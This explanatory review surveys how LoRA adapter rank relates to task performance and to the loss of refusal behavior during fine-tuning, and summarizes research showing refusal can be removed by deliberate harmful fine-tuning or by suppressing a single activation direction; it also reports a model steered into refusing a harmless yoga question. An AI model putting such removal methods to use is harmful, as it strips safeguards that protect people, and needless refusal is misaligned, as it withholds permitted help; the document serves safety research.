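# Adapter capacity and the loss of refusal behavior in fine-tuned language models

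## What is a low-rank adapter, and what does it mean for one to remove refusal?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fits a trained language model to a new job by training an adapter, a small set of numbers added to the model, while the model's original weights stay frozen. Companies and hobbyists use LoRA to make a general chat model better at, say, medical questions or a house style of writing, because it takes far less memory than retraining the whole model. Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, but they can lose some of that habit during later training, including training with LoRA, sometimes even when the new data has nothing to do with harm. Researchers disagree about whether the properties that make an adapter good at its task also make it bad for refusal, partly because studies use the same words for different things.

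### The matrices and the habit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) for every word or piece of a word in the text and updates it, mostly by multiplying it by weight matrices, the large grids of numbers that training adjusts. A layer has two parts, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between words. Its query and key matrices determine how much each word draws on the others, its value matrix determines what information the word takes from them, and its output matrix turns the result into an update to the word's vector. The MLP works on each word separately. In models such as Llama and Qwen, it has three matrices, called the up, gate and down projections. The up and gate projections each expand the vector, the layer multiplies the two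 results entry by entry, and the down projection returns the product to the original width.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers someone wants. At each step, an optimizer adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, and the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. In full fine-tuning, the optimizer can adjust every weight.

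Refusal itself comes from training of this sort. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains it in two stages. The model first learns from example answers that follow the company's safety policy. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and a scoring model rewards the good ones. Under the older scheme, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, so that safe general information can earn more than a bare refusal. Under both schemes, the refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and later training can disturb it.

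### The LoRA formula

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a hypothesis: the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model. They froze each weight matrix W and trained a correction made from two thin matrices:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. A maps each input vector to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to a correction the same size as W's output. The layer multiplies this correction by α/r, where α is a constant, and adds it to W's output. The correction can therefore respond to only r features of the input and change the output in only r independent directions. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the original model.

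A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as the matrix holds. Doubling the rank doubles the count. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, rank-1 adapters on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, hold about three million numbers in total.

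An adapter's capacity is how much it can represent or store. It depends on the adapter's rank, its mathematical form, and which matrices it covers. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, so a "rank-16 LoRA" in their sense is much smaller than one that also covers the MLP.

### Nominal rank and stable rank

The r in the formula is the nominal rank, the maximum number of directions the adapter can use. A trained adapter may use far fewer.

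Any matrix can be written as a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The ordinary rank counts every direction whose strength isn't zero, however weak. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths (the squared Frobenius norm) divided by the square of the largest strength. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) states that the stable rank is always between 1 and the ordinary rank.

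A rank-16 matrix with one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 0.5 has a stable rank of about 1.04. The squared singular values sum to 100 + 15 × 0.25 = 103.75, which is then divided by the largest of them, 100. If all sixteen singular values were 10, the stable rank would be 16. Both matrices have the same nominal rank and take the same amount of compute to train.

Real adapters often resemble the lopsided one. Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLAR*, trained rank-32 adapters on Llama-2-7B and found that the stable rank was close to 1 in many layers and as low as 1.06. The optimizer seems to contribute to this. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) examined single training steps of a rank-128 adapter on the small model GPT-2. With AdamW, a standard optimizer, the steps touched nearly every available direction but had a low stable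 rank, while a newer optimizer called Muon spread its changes over more of them. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, measured a related quantity, effective rank, and found that LoRA at high nominal rank used only a small fraction of that rank. Those runs failed at their task, so they are weaker evidence about adapters that work.

Raising r from 8 to 64 may therefore increase the adapter's capacity much more than it changes the update the adapter learns. Weak directions in that update might still affect how the model behaves, since a small change in the right place can be enough. Stable rank gives them little weight because it squares each direction's strength, so a direction with a twentieth of the top strength adds only 1/400 to the total.

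### Accidental erosion and deliberate removal

The concern that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The study fine-tuned two chat models for a single pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Each model then received 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increases after Dolly were somewhat smaller (0.6% to 12.1%, and 4.5% to 23.9%). The Llama figures come from full fine-tuning, and the comparison of adapter types is in an appendix, so the main result shows the effect but does not link it to LoRA.

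Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models, all on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the data. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, whereas school maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left it intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems reduced refusal by 23 to 35 points. Every LoRA run used rank 16 on the attention matrices, so the study can't show whether rank affects the loss of refusal.

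Fine-tuning meant to remove refusal weakens it much more than fine-tuning for other purposes. When Qi and colleagues trained on explicitly harmful material, the harmfulness rate reached about 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama. Some studies measure the effects of both kinds of fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense, tests its models after harmful fine-tuning and, separately, after fine-tuning on maths problems.

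So "does capacity make refusal easier to lose?" is really two questions:

- Does benign fine-tuning erode more refusal as the adapter's capacity grows?
- Does deliberate removal become easier as capacity grows?

Adapter capacity can affect refusal differently in benign fine-tuning and in deliberate removal. In benign fine-tuning, the training objective doesn't reward the loss of refusal, so any loss is a side effect. It might grow with capacity, because there is more room for unplanned changes, or shrink, because the adapter can fit the task without disturbing much else. In deliberate removal, the objective rewards the loss directly. If removing refusal takes only a small change, the smallest adapter may be enough, and extra capacity wouldn't make it easier. The benign case matters to a firm that wants its customer-service model to stay safe, and deliberate removal matters to a developer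 deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

### Counting harmful answers

Most studies measure the damage with a harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Papers also call it attack success rate, harmfulness rate or harmful compliance, and their definitions vary. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that received the worst of five grades. Cao and colleagues counted every answer that a judge model labeled as compliance, with separate labels for refusals, incoherent text and deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative). *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) mainly reports the share of answers that a safety classifier flags. A rate of 16% therefore means something different in each of these studies, even if the judges make no mistakes.

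The rate also differs from 100% minus the refusal rate, because a model that deflects or produces gibberish has neither refused nor helped. The difference is larger for models trained in the style of GPT-5, since a safe and useful answer to a delicate question would count as a failure to refuse.

In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and Ministral-8B with 24.3%, so the rise in compliance is more informative than the final level when comparing adapters. Their runs that differed only in the random seed ended up a median of 5 points apart, and 26 points apart in one case. A gap of a few points between two ranks, each trained once, could easily be due to chance.

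### Three ways to compare two ranks

If a model trained with a rank-64 adapter gives more harmful answers than one trained with a rank-8 adapter, the conclusions we can draw depend on what the experimenter held equal.

Comparing adapters of different rank r under "the same settings" is ambiguous, even when the data, number of steps and learning rate are all held fixed, because r also appears in the multiplier α/r. If α is fixed at 32, the multiplier is 4 at rank 8 but 0.5 at rank 64. Setting α equal to r, which is also common, keeps the multiplier at 1 for both ranks.

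Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how this multiplier affects the learning rate needed at each rank. Let m be the whole multiplier, η the learning rate and n the width of the matrix. With B starting at zero, and under a simplified model of the optimizer, each training step changes the layer's output by an amount that grows like ηmr or η²mrn, whichever is larger. Keeping that change steady as the rank grows requires a learning rate proportional to 1/√(mr). If m is 1, quadrupling the rank calls for halving the learning rate. If m is 1/r, the rank cancels out and one learning rate suits all ranks. (The rule is different if A starts at zero instead of B.) So with m at 1 and a shared learning rate, the higher-rank adapter also takes bigger steps. This complicates a study of refusal, because Qi and colleagues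 found that larger learning rates generally led to more harmful answers.

A fairer test might tune each adapter for its task by trying a range of learning rates at every rank and keeping the best. Thinking Machines did this for ranks from 1 to 512, but it isn't the norm. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) audited 64 LoRA studies and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. When Lee and colleagues tuned nine LoRA variants properly, the best performance of each was within 1–2% of plain LoRA's. These findings concern task performance, but a fixed learning rate could just as well create a spurious difference in refusal. A drawback of tuning is that the two adapters may end up with different task scores. If the rank-64 model loses more refusal and has also learned more, it's hard to say which of the two is due to rank.

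The remaining option is to compare adapters at equal task score, by training each one to the same accuracy and then measuring harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for something close to this, saying that safety comparisons need to be anchored to a specific capability goal. In their own runs, task accuracy rose through five passes over the data for nearly all models and tasks, while harmful answers generally increased in the first two passes and then declined. If two adapters learn at different speeds, which one appears more harmful could therefore depend on when harm is measured. Matching scores can be difficult in practice, because a small adapter may need many more steps to reach the target, or may never reach it.

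The way ranks are compared can reverse the result, as it did in a study of subliminal learning. In this kind of learning, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers starts naming the cat as its favorite animal. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, first compared ranks at one shared learning rate. The effect was weak at the lowest ranks, rose, and fell again at high ones. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased. It had looked weak at low ranks only because they needed a much larger learning rate. However, Feng and colleagues tuned for the strongest side effect, whereas a practitioner would tune for performance on the task. With 500,000 training examples, the differences between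 ranks nearly disappeared. The direction of the trend shouldn't be assumed to hold for refusal, but benign erosion is also a side effect of fine-tuning on unrelated data.

### Intrinsic or incidental

The work of Qi and colleagues suggests two possible explanations for the loss of refusal. The first is an inherent tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training a model to help also makes it less likely to decline. Applied to adapters, this becomes the intrinsic explanation: the capacity that lets an adapter learn its task also lets it overwrite refusal, so giving an adapter much of this capacity puts refusal at risk. Their results on learning rate and batch size point toward the incidental explanation, in which refusal is weakened by choices that accompany a given adapter, such as the step size, the data or the length of training, and survives under different choices.

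If the link between adapter rank and loss of refusal is intrinsic, a difference between ranks should persist after careful tuning and at equal task score, and no change to the training procedure should achieve full task performance while preserving refusal. If the link is incidental, the difference should shrink or vanish under these fairer comparisons. The answer could also differ between accidental and deliberate loss of refusal, since a better learning rate may help the firm with the customer-service model but do nothing to stop a person who is trying to remove refusal and can choose whatever settings work.

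## How much task performance does adapter capacity buy?

The intrinsic explanation assumes that capacity helps an adapter learn its task. Sometimes it does, but people train adapters at ranks from 1 to several hundred, and over much of that range extra rank makes little difference to task performance. If a firm can lower its adapter's rank without losing accuracy, its choice of rank doesn't force a tradeoff between accuracy and refusal.

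### What an adapter of a given rank can represent

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked how high the rank must be before some adapter exists that turns a frozen network into a chosen target network exactly. In their simplest case, both networks only multiply matrices. The frozen one multiplies its input by L square matrices in turn, W₁ to W_L, and the target multiplies it by a single matrix T. Call the gap between them E = T − W_L⋯W₁. If every frozen matrix gets an adapter of rank R, the smallest error that any choice of adapters can reach is

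min ‖(W_L + ΔW_L)⋯(W₁ + ΔW₁) − T‖ = σₖ₊₁(E), with k = RL

where σₖ₊₁(E) is the singular value of E in place k + 1, counting from the largest. The error is zero once R times L is at least the rank of E.

The proof builds on a classical theorem about low-rank approximation. The best rank-k approximation of a matrix keeps its k strongest directions and drops the rest, leaving an error equal to the next singular value. The difference between the adapted product and the original one can be written as a sum of L terms, each of which has an adapter as a factor and so has rank at most R. Together the adapters can therefore change the product by a matrix of rank at most RL, which means they can't approximate E better than the best rank-RL matrix does. To show that they can do equally well, Zeng and Lee split that matrix into L pieces and solve for one adapter at a time, using inverses to undo the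 matrices on either side. This requires the matrices to be invertible, which random ones almost always are. Ranks thus add up with depth, so rank-4 adapters on 32 successive matrices can change the product by a matrix of rank 128.

Real networks apply a nonlinear step between matrices. In a fully connected network this is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Zeng and Lee choose offsets so large that the ReLUs in the intermediate layers never receive a negative number, so a block of layers behaves like a single matrix. They assign M frozen layers to each target layer, where M is the frozen network's depth divided by the target's, rounded down. An exact match exists if R is at least the largest rank gap between a target layer and its block, divided by M. For random weights, the condition becomes R ≥ D/M, where D is the width of the network.

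A transformer can be adapted to match a target of the same size if R is at least half the largest rank gap in any block, so half the embedding size (the length of each word's vector) is enough. The proof leaves out skip connections, which real transformers have. In the worst case, with vectors of length 4096, the guaranteed rank is 2048, and a rank-2048 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix trains as many numbers as the matrix holds. A lower rank may be enough when the target is close to the frozen model, as a fine-tuned model often is, because the gap may then have a low rank.

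These results concern which adapters exist. Zeng and Lee don't address whether training finds them or whether the adapted model works on new data. They also require the adapted model to match the target exactly on every input, which is much more than a task normally requires. The theorem puts no condition on the target's behavior, so the target could be a model that has learned the new task and still refuses harmful requests. An adapter that matches this target may exist even if no ordinary training run finds it.

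### Training at ranks from 1 to 512

Thinking Machines measured the performance that training actually reaches, in a tuned comparison of adapter ranks 1 to 512 and full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The supervised runs made one pass over either Tulu3, a collection of instruction-following examples, or part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. Performance was scored by log loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the word that comes next.

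High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve. Low-rank adapters followed it at first, then fell behind, generally sooner at lower ranks. They kept improving, but each additional example helped less. This suggests that a small adapter does as well as a large one until it runs out of capacity.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, and it changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and this gap was about the same at every rank. Thinking Machines suspects the cause is LoRA's product form BA, which is harder to optimize than a single matrix.

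Adapter placement mattered more than parameter count. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 adapter on only the MLP matrices (0.24 billion parameters) learned better than a rank-256 adapter on only the attention matrices (0.25 billion). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters gave no further improvement. This may be because most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLPs, and early in fine-tuning, the matrices with the most parameters have the most influence on how one training example changes the model's other predictions. Log loss doesn't measure whether placement also affects refusal.

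In reinforcement learning, extra rank did not improve task performance. Rank-1 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on MATH, a harder set. On a larger set with Qwen3-8B, training progressed almost identically at the different ranks and under full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines had expected this after comparing how many bits the training run supplies with how many the adapter can hold. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or 320,000 in total. The model learns from each attempt only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit, so the whole run supplies at most about 320,000 bits. Earlier work estimated that whole models store two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter's three million parameters could hold six million bits, nearly 19 times what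 the run supplies.

Supervised examples contain far more information. Text carries very roughly one bit per token (a word or piece of a word), so 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would contain about ten million bits, more than the rank-1 adapter could hold. Both numbers are upper limits, though. A model can learn a task without memorizing every answer word for word, and the one-bit limit applies to methods that give a single reward per attempt.

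### Why different ranks start out together

Under α/r scaling, learning curves at different ranks coincide at the start of training. They matched so closely that the Thinking Machines team worried a bug was making the code ignore the rank setting.

This is because BA is a sum of r products, each made from one column of B and one row of A. Multiplying by α/r turns this sum into α times an average. Every column and row starts from the same distribution whatever the rank, so the first training step changes each product by the same expected amount. An average of 512 such changes is less noisy than an average of 8 but has the same expected size.

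The curves separated later in training, and the gap between rank 16 and rank 256 kept widening. A short run under α/r scaling is therefore a weak test of capacity, since adapters of different ranks may perform similarly only because none has had time to reach its capacity.

### Bits per parameter

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, directly measured how much information adapters can store. They trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and knowledge of language doesn't help predict it. If the adapted model can encode the sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404.

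The longest runs, of 256,000 steps, used a tiny language model with 2.2 million parameters:

| Trained part | Rank | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | – | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all matrices | 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP matrices | 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on all matrices | 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on attention matrices | 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
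| Adapter on all matrices | 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

At nearly equal size, the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much information per parameter as the attention adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much (2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53), although attention adapters on that model were sensitive to the learning rate and better tuning might narrow the gap. The MLP adapter's advantage agrees with Thinking Machines' result on adapter placement, and it holds even for data with no structure to learn. An attention adapter affects the prediction at a given position less directly than an MLP adapter does, by changing what that position takes from earlier ones.

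At two bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of a seven-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues tested no models with more than 1.5 billion parameters.

Between ranks 1 and 16, doubling the rank slightly more than doubled total storage. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on invented phone-book entries and on false facts that contradicted what the models had already learned, using ranks from 2 to 1024. At this larger scale, higher ranks still stored more, but the amount stored per parameter peaked at a low rank and then declined. Each rank also had a load beyond which recall dropped. When they split a long phone book among several small adapters, these beat one large adapter with the same total number of parameters,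 provided that the right small adapter was always used.

The two results probably differ because of how the models were trained. Tan and colleagues trained their small model until the readings had nearly stopped rising, whereas Back and colleagues used a fixed training setup and measured how much an adapter could learn before recall fell below a threshold. A large adapter may have more capacity than a training run of ordinary length can use.

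### Adapters with a few dozen parameters

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a rank-1 adapter is much bigger than it needs to be. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. It takes the few strongest directions of each frozen weight matrix, recombines them using fixed random matrices, and trains only the mixture coefficients. Many layers can share these coefficients, so the adapter can have as few as one trained parameter.

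Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training on the same problems reached only 83% and 84% at those sizes, and needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The paper also cites earlier work in which the same model scored 88.2% without this training, so part of the 15-point gain may come from how the answers were formatted or evaluated.

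A second experiment trained the same model on hard MATH problems and averaged its accuracy over six tests:

| Trained parameters | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2 |

The first 196 parameters bring 87% of the improvement that full fine-tuning brings. (Both the untrained and the fully fine-tuned scores come from earlier work.)

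Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs so much more capacity than reinforcement learning because a worked answer doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to absorb them all. They suggest that a reward, by contrast, picks out the features that led to success. Tan and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition by both methods, to about the same accuracy. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and reinforcement learning about 57. They also planted secret two-digit codes in another task's data. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the codes, and reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a code and so hardly ever earned a reward for one.

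Other work finds that reinforcement learning makes small changes. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), models with rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices, which held less than half a percent of the model's parameters, were as accurate on GSM8K and a 500-problem version of MATH as models trained by reinforcement learning. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a case closer to safety training, in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained on human preferences.

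The 13-parameter result may not generalize far. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and some researchers suspect that Qwen's original training included similar problems. All the TinyLoRA tests were also in maths. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. That seems plausible, and it would mean that changing a habit takes much less capacity than adding facts. Refusal looks more like a habit than a body of facts, which is one reason to doubt that losing it requires a large adapter.

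### The directions a trained adapter uses

Large adapters also use only part of their rank. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of maths, translation and instructions in Hausa, with adapters on the MLP down projections. The effective rank was 145 for a rank-256 adapter (57%) and 265 for a rank-512 adapter (52%).

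These numbers look very different from the stable ranks near 1 that Lion and colleagues reported, but effective rank gives weak directions more weight than stable rank does because it doesn't square the singular values. To calculate it, Sawada and Goyal divide each singular value by the sum of them all, compute the entropy of the resulting shares, and take its exponential. The lopsided rank-16 matrix used earlier to illustrate a stable rank of 1.04 has an effective rank of about 6.3.

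In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, which are old and small models, on three standard language-understanding tasks. They raised the nominal rank from 1 to the width of the layer and tuned the learning rate for each configuration. The stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than the nominal rank and stayed within a narrow range. Accuracy declined once the stable rank of the adapted weights passed a threshold that varied with the task and model. They conclude that LoRA works well because training keeps its updates simple.

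Lion and colleagues, by contrast, see the collapse to a few directions as wasteful, and they designed an alternative adapter, PoLAR, to keep the stable rank higher. It improved accuracy on models from 350 million to 27 billion parameters, often by more at higher ranks. So some of the unused rank could improve performance if training made better use of it.

In Sawada and Goyal's experiment, raising the adapter's rank from 4 to 512 improved its fit to the training data but increased forgetting. Perplexity (a version of log loss, so lower is better) fell from 6.10 to 4.38 on the training mixture and rose from 13.62 to 15.53 on Wikipedia text, which they used to measure forgetting. They then added a term to the training objective that encourages the adapter to spread its update over more directions. At rank 512, this lowered Wikipedia perplexity by 1.04, more than half of the increase, and left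 the fit to the training data almost unchanged.

Much of the forgetting at high rank therefore came from how training used the rank. Spreading the update may not be what helped, because an adapter with a capped update size did about as well in a related comparison. Forgetting Wikipedia is also not the same as losing refusal, but this side effect grew with rank under ordinary training and shrank under a modified objective. Loss of refusal should follow the same pattern if the incidental explanation is right.

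### Where more rank pays

On question answering, raising the rank seems to stop helping at fairly low ranks. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, tested a range of ranks on several reasoning and recall datasets. LoRA was competitive with full fine-tuning and sometimes better, particularly on reasoning tasks at certain ranks, so the best choice seems to depend on the task. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports scores for one large question-answering set. On questions from the training domain, scores were 42.8, 43.0 and 43.2 at ranks 16, 32 and 64, and 42.1 at rank 128. On questions from other domains, scores were about 41.4 at each of the three lower ranks and 38.9 at rank 128.

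*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary ranks can be too low. The researchers trained models to act as customer-service agents that follow a flowchart, asking for details, branching on the replies and reaching the right ending. A judge model graded 200 simulated conversations per condition from 1 to 5. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for task success, while LoRA scored 2.50, 2.54, 2.44 and 2.10 at ranks 16, 32, 64 and 128. On insurance claims, which had the most complicated flowchart and used a larger model, raising the rank from 32 to 128 improved the score from 1.90 to 2.10, compared with 4.47 for full fine-tuning. A second judge model found smaller gaps in the same direction.

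The drop at rank 128 on travel booking may have little to do with capacity. Dennis and colleagues set α to twice the rank and used the same learning rate for every adapter. With α set this way, the rule that Chen and colleagues derived implies that the learning rate at rank 128 should have been the rank 16 rate divided by about 2.8, so the largest adapter's training steps were probably too big. The learning rate is less likely to explain LoRA's shortfall against full fine-tuning, because LoRA's rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, the ratio that Thinking Machines found to work best.

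Dennis and colleagues attribute the shortfall to limited rank. They found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had an average effective rank between 761 and 1,026, and that even the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the update's squared size. They conclude that poor optimization is not the cause, but these measurements don't rule it out. Full fine-tuning arrived at a high-rank solution, but a lower-rank solution might work equally well, and some of the high-rank change might not improve task performance.

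They also found that, on conversations held out from training, the rank-32 adapter had a lower log loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89) but was much worse at following the procedure. This complicates the Thinking Machines results, because two methods with equal log loss may behave quite differently, and the supervised comparisons at Thinking Machines used only log loss.

When training data is scarce and partly mislabeled, extra rank can hurt performance. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, fine-tuned a small image classifier on 5,000 pictures after giving a fifth of them random wrong labels. The loss on new pictures was lowest at rank 1, rose steeply at the ranks where the adapter became able to memorize the wrong labels, and peaked at rank 64. It then fell, but the adapter matched full training of the same matrices only when it had four times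 as many parameters as they did. With correct labels, the loss rose only mildly with rank. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, rank 1 came close to full training with under 1% of the parameters, and some ranks in the hundreds came closer still.

Higher rank improves task performance when supervised data contain more than a smaller adapter can store, as with a large instruction set or a long list of facts, and perhaps when the model must learn a branching procedure. It makes almost no difference in reinforcement learning with one reward per attempt, or in a supervised run that ends before the smaller adapter is full. Thinking Machines judges that most fine-tuning falls within the range where LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. Many adapters in use probably have a rank well above what their task needs. The size of this excess, or overshoot, also appears in a theorem about the trade-off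 between learning a task and keeping refusal.

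## How many dimensions does refusal occupy inside a model?

Most of the evidence suggests that a simple change can remove a model's refusals. An adapter's surplus rank would matter a great deal if the change were too complicated for small adapters to make. Researchers can turn a chat model's refusals up or down by acting on one or a few of the thousands of dimensions in its activations, the values that its word vectors take while it runs. Their estimates of how many dimensions refusal has differ, partly because they count different things.

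### One direction in thirteen models

A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of a word's vector, and a model can represent a concept by how strongly that pattern is present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

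Researchers found a direction that affects refusal in every model they tested. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, which indicates that the direction is enough to cause refusal. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Weakening the direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, which indicates that they depend on it to refuse. The result held both for models that had learned to refuse from example answers and for models trained on human preferences.

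The study found the pattern in thirteen models, which is good evidence that it is common. But the study treated all refusals as a single behavior, and directions other than the one it found may also work.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many more. They searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. The regions are cones: each is the set of all directions

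λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are n perpendicular directions and none of the weights λ is negative. (A negative weight would push the model away from refusing.) In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions.

To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and measured how well each one controlled refusal. As the cone's dimension rose, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models. Larger models may have more room for directions that work well because their word vectors are longer, with 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

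Each direction in a cone is meant to control refusal on its own, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't imply that changing refusal takes five directions. The cone's dimension measures how many ways there are to control refusal. An adapter has to find only one of them, so a larger cone makes its task easier.

With backup mechanisms, by contrast, a change to one could leave the others working. Wollschläger and colleagues found some evidence of such mechanisms. They first showed that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. Suppressing one also weakened the other in later layers, because the network mixes them. They then searched for directions that could each be suppressed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several, though each new one controlled refusal less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, acting on several together had more effect than acting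 on one, with diminishing returns. All the searches used the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat. Six concerned safety or content policy, two concerned abilities the model lacks, two concerned unclear or incomplete questions, and one was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests. For each kind, they calculated a direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that don't.

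The eleven directions differed, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 between pairs (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). A few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled those for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.5 is high. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because most of the directions were measured against the same pool of harmless prompts.

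Strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. In Gemma, all eleven directions raised refusal to at least 92% on both groups. Results for Llama and Qwen were mostly similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had little effect on Qwen. The wording of the refusals varied more. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly affect how a model refuses, and that whether it refuses depends on something the directions share.

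Weakening the directions had less uniform effects. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were incomplete, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. A direction calculated from all eleven kinds of refusal reduced every kind. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, and found a small core of features common to all the refusals and a long tail of specialized ones.

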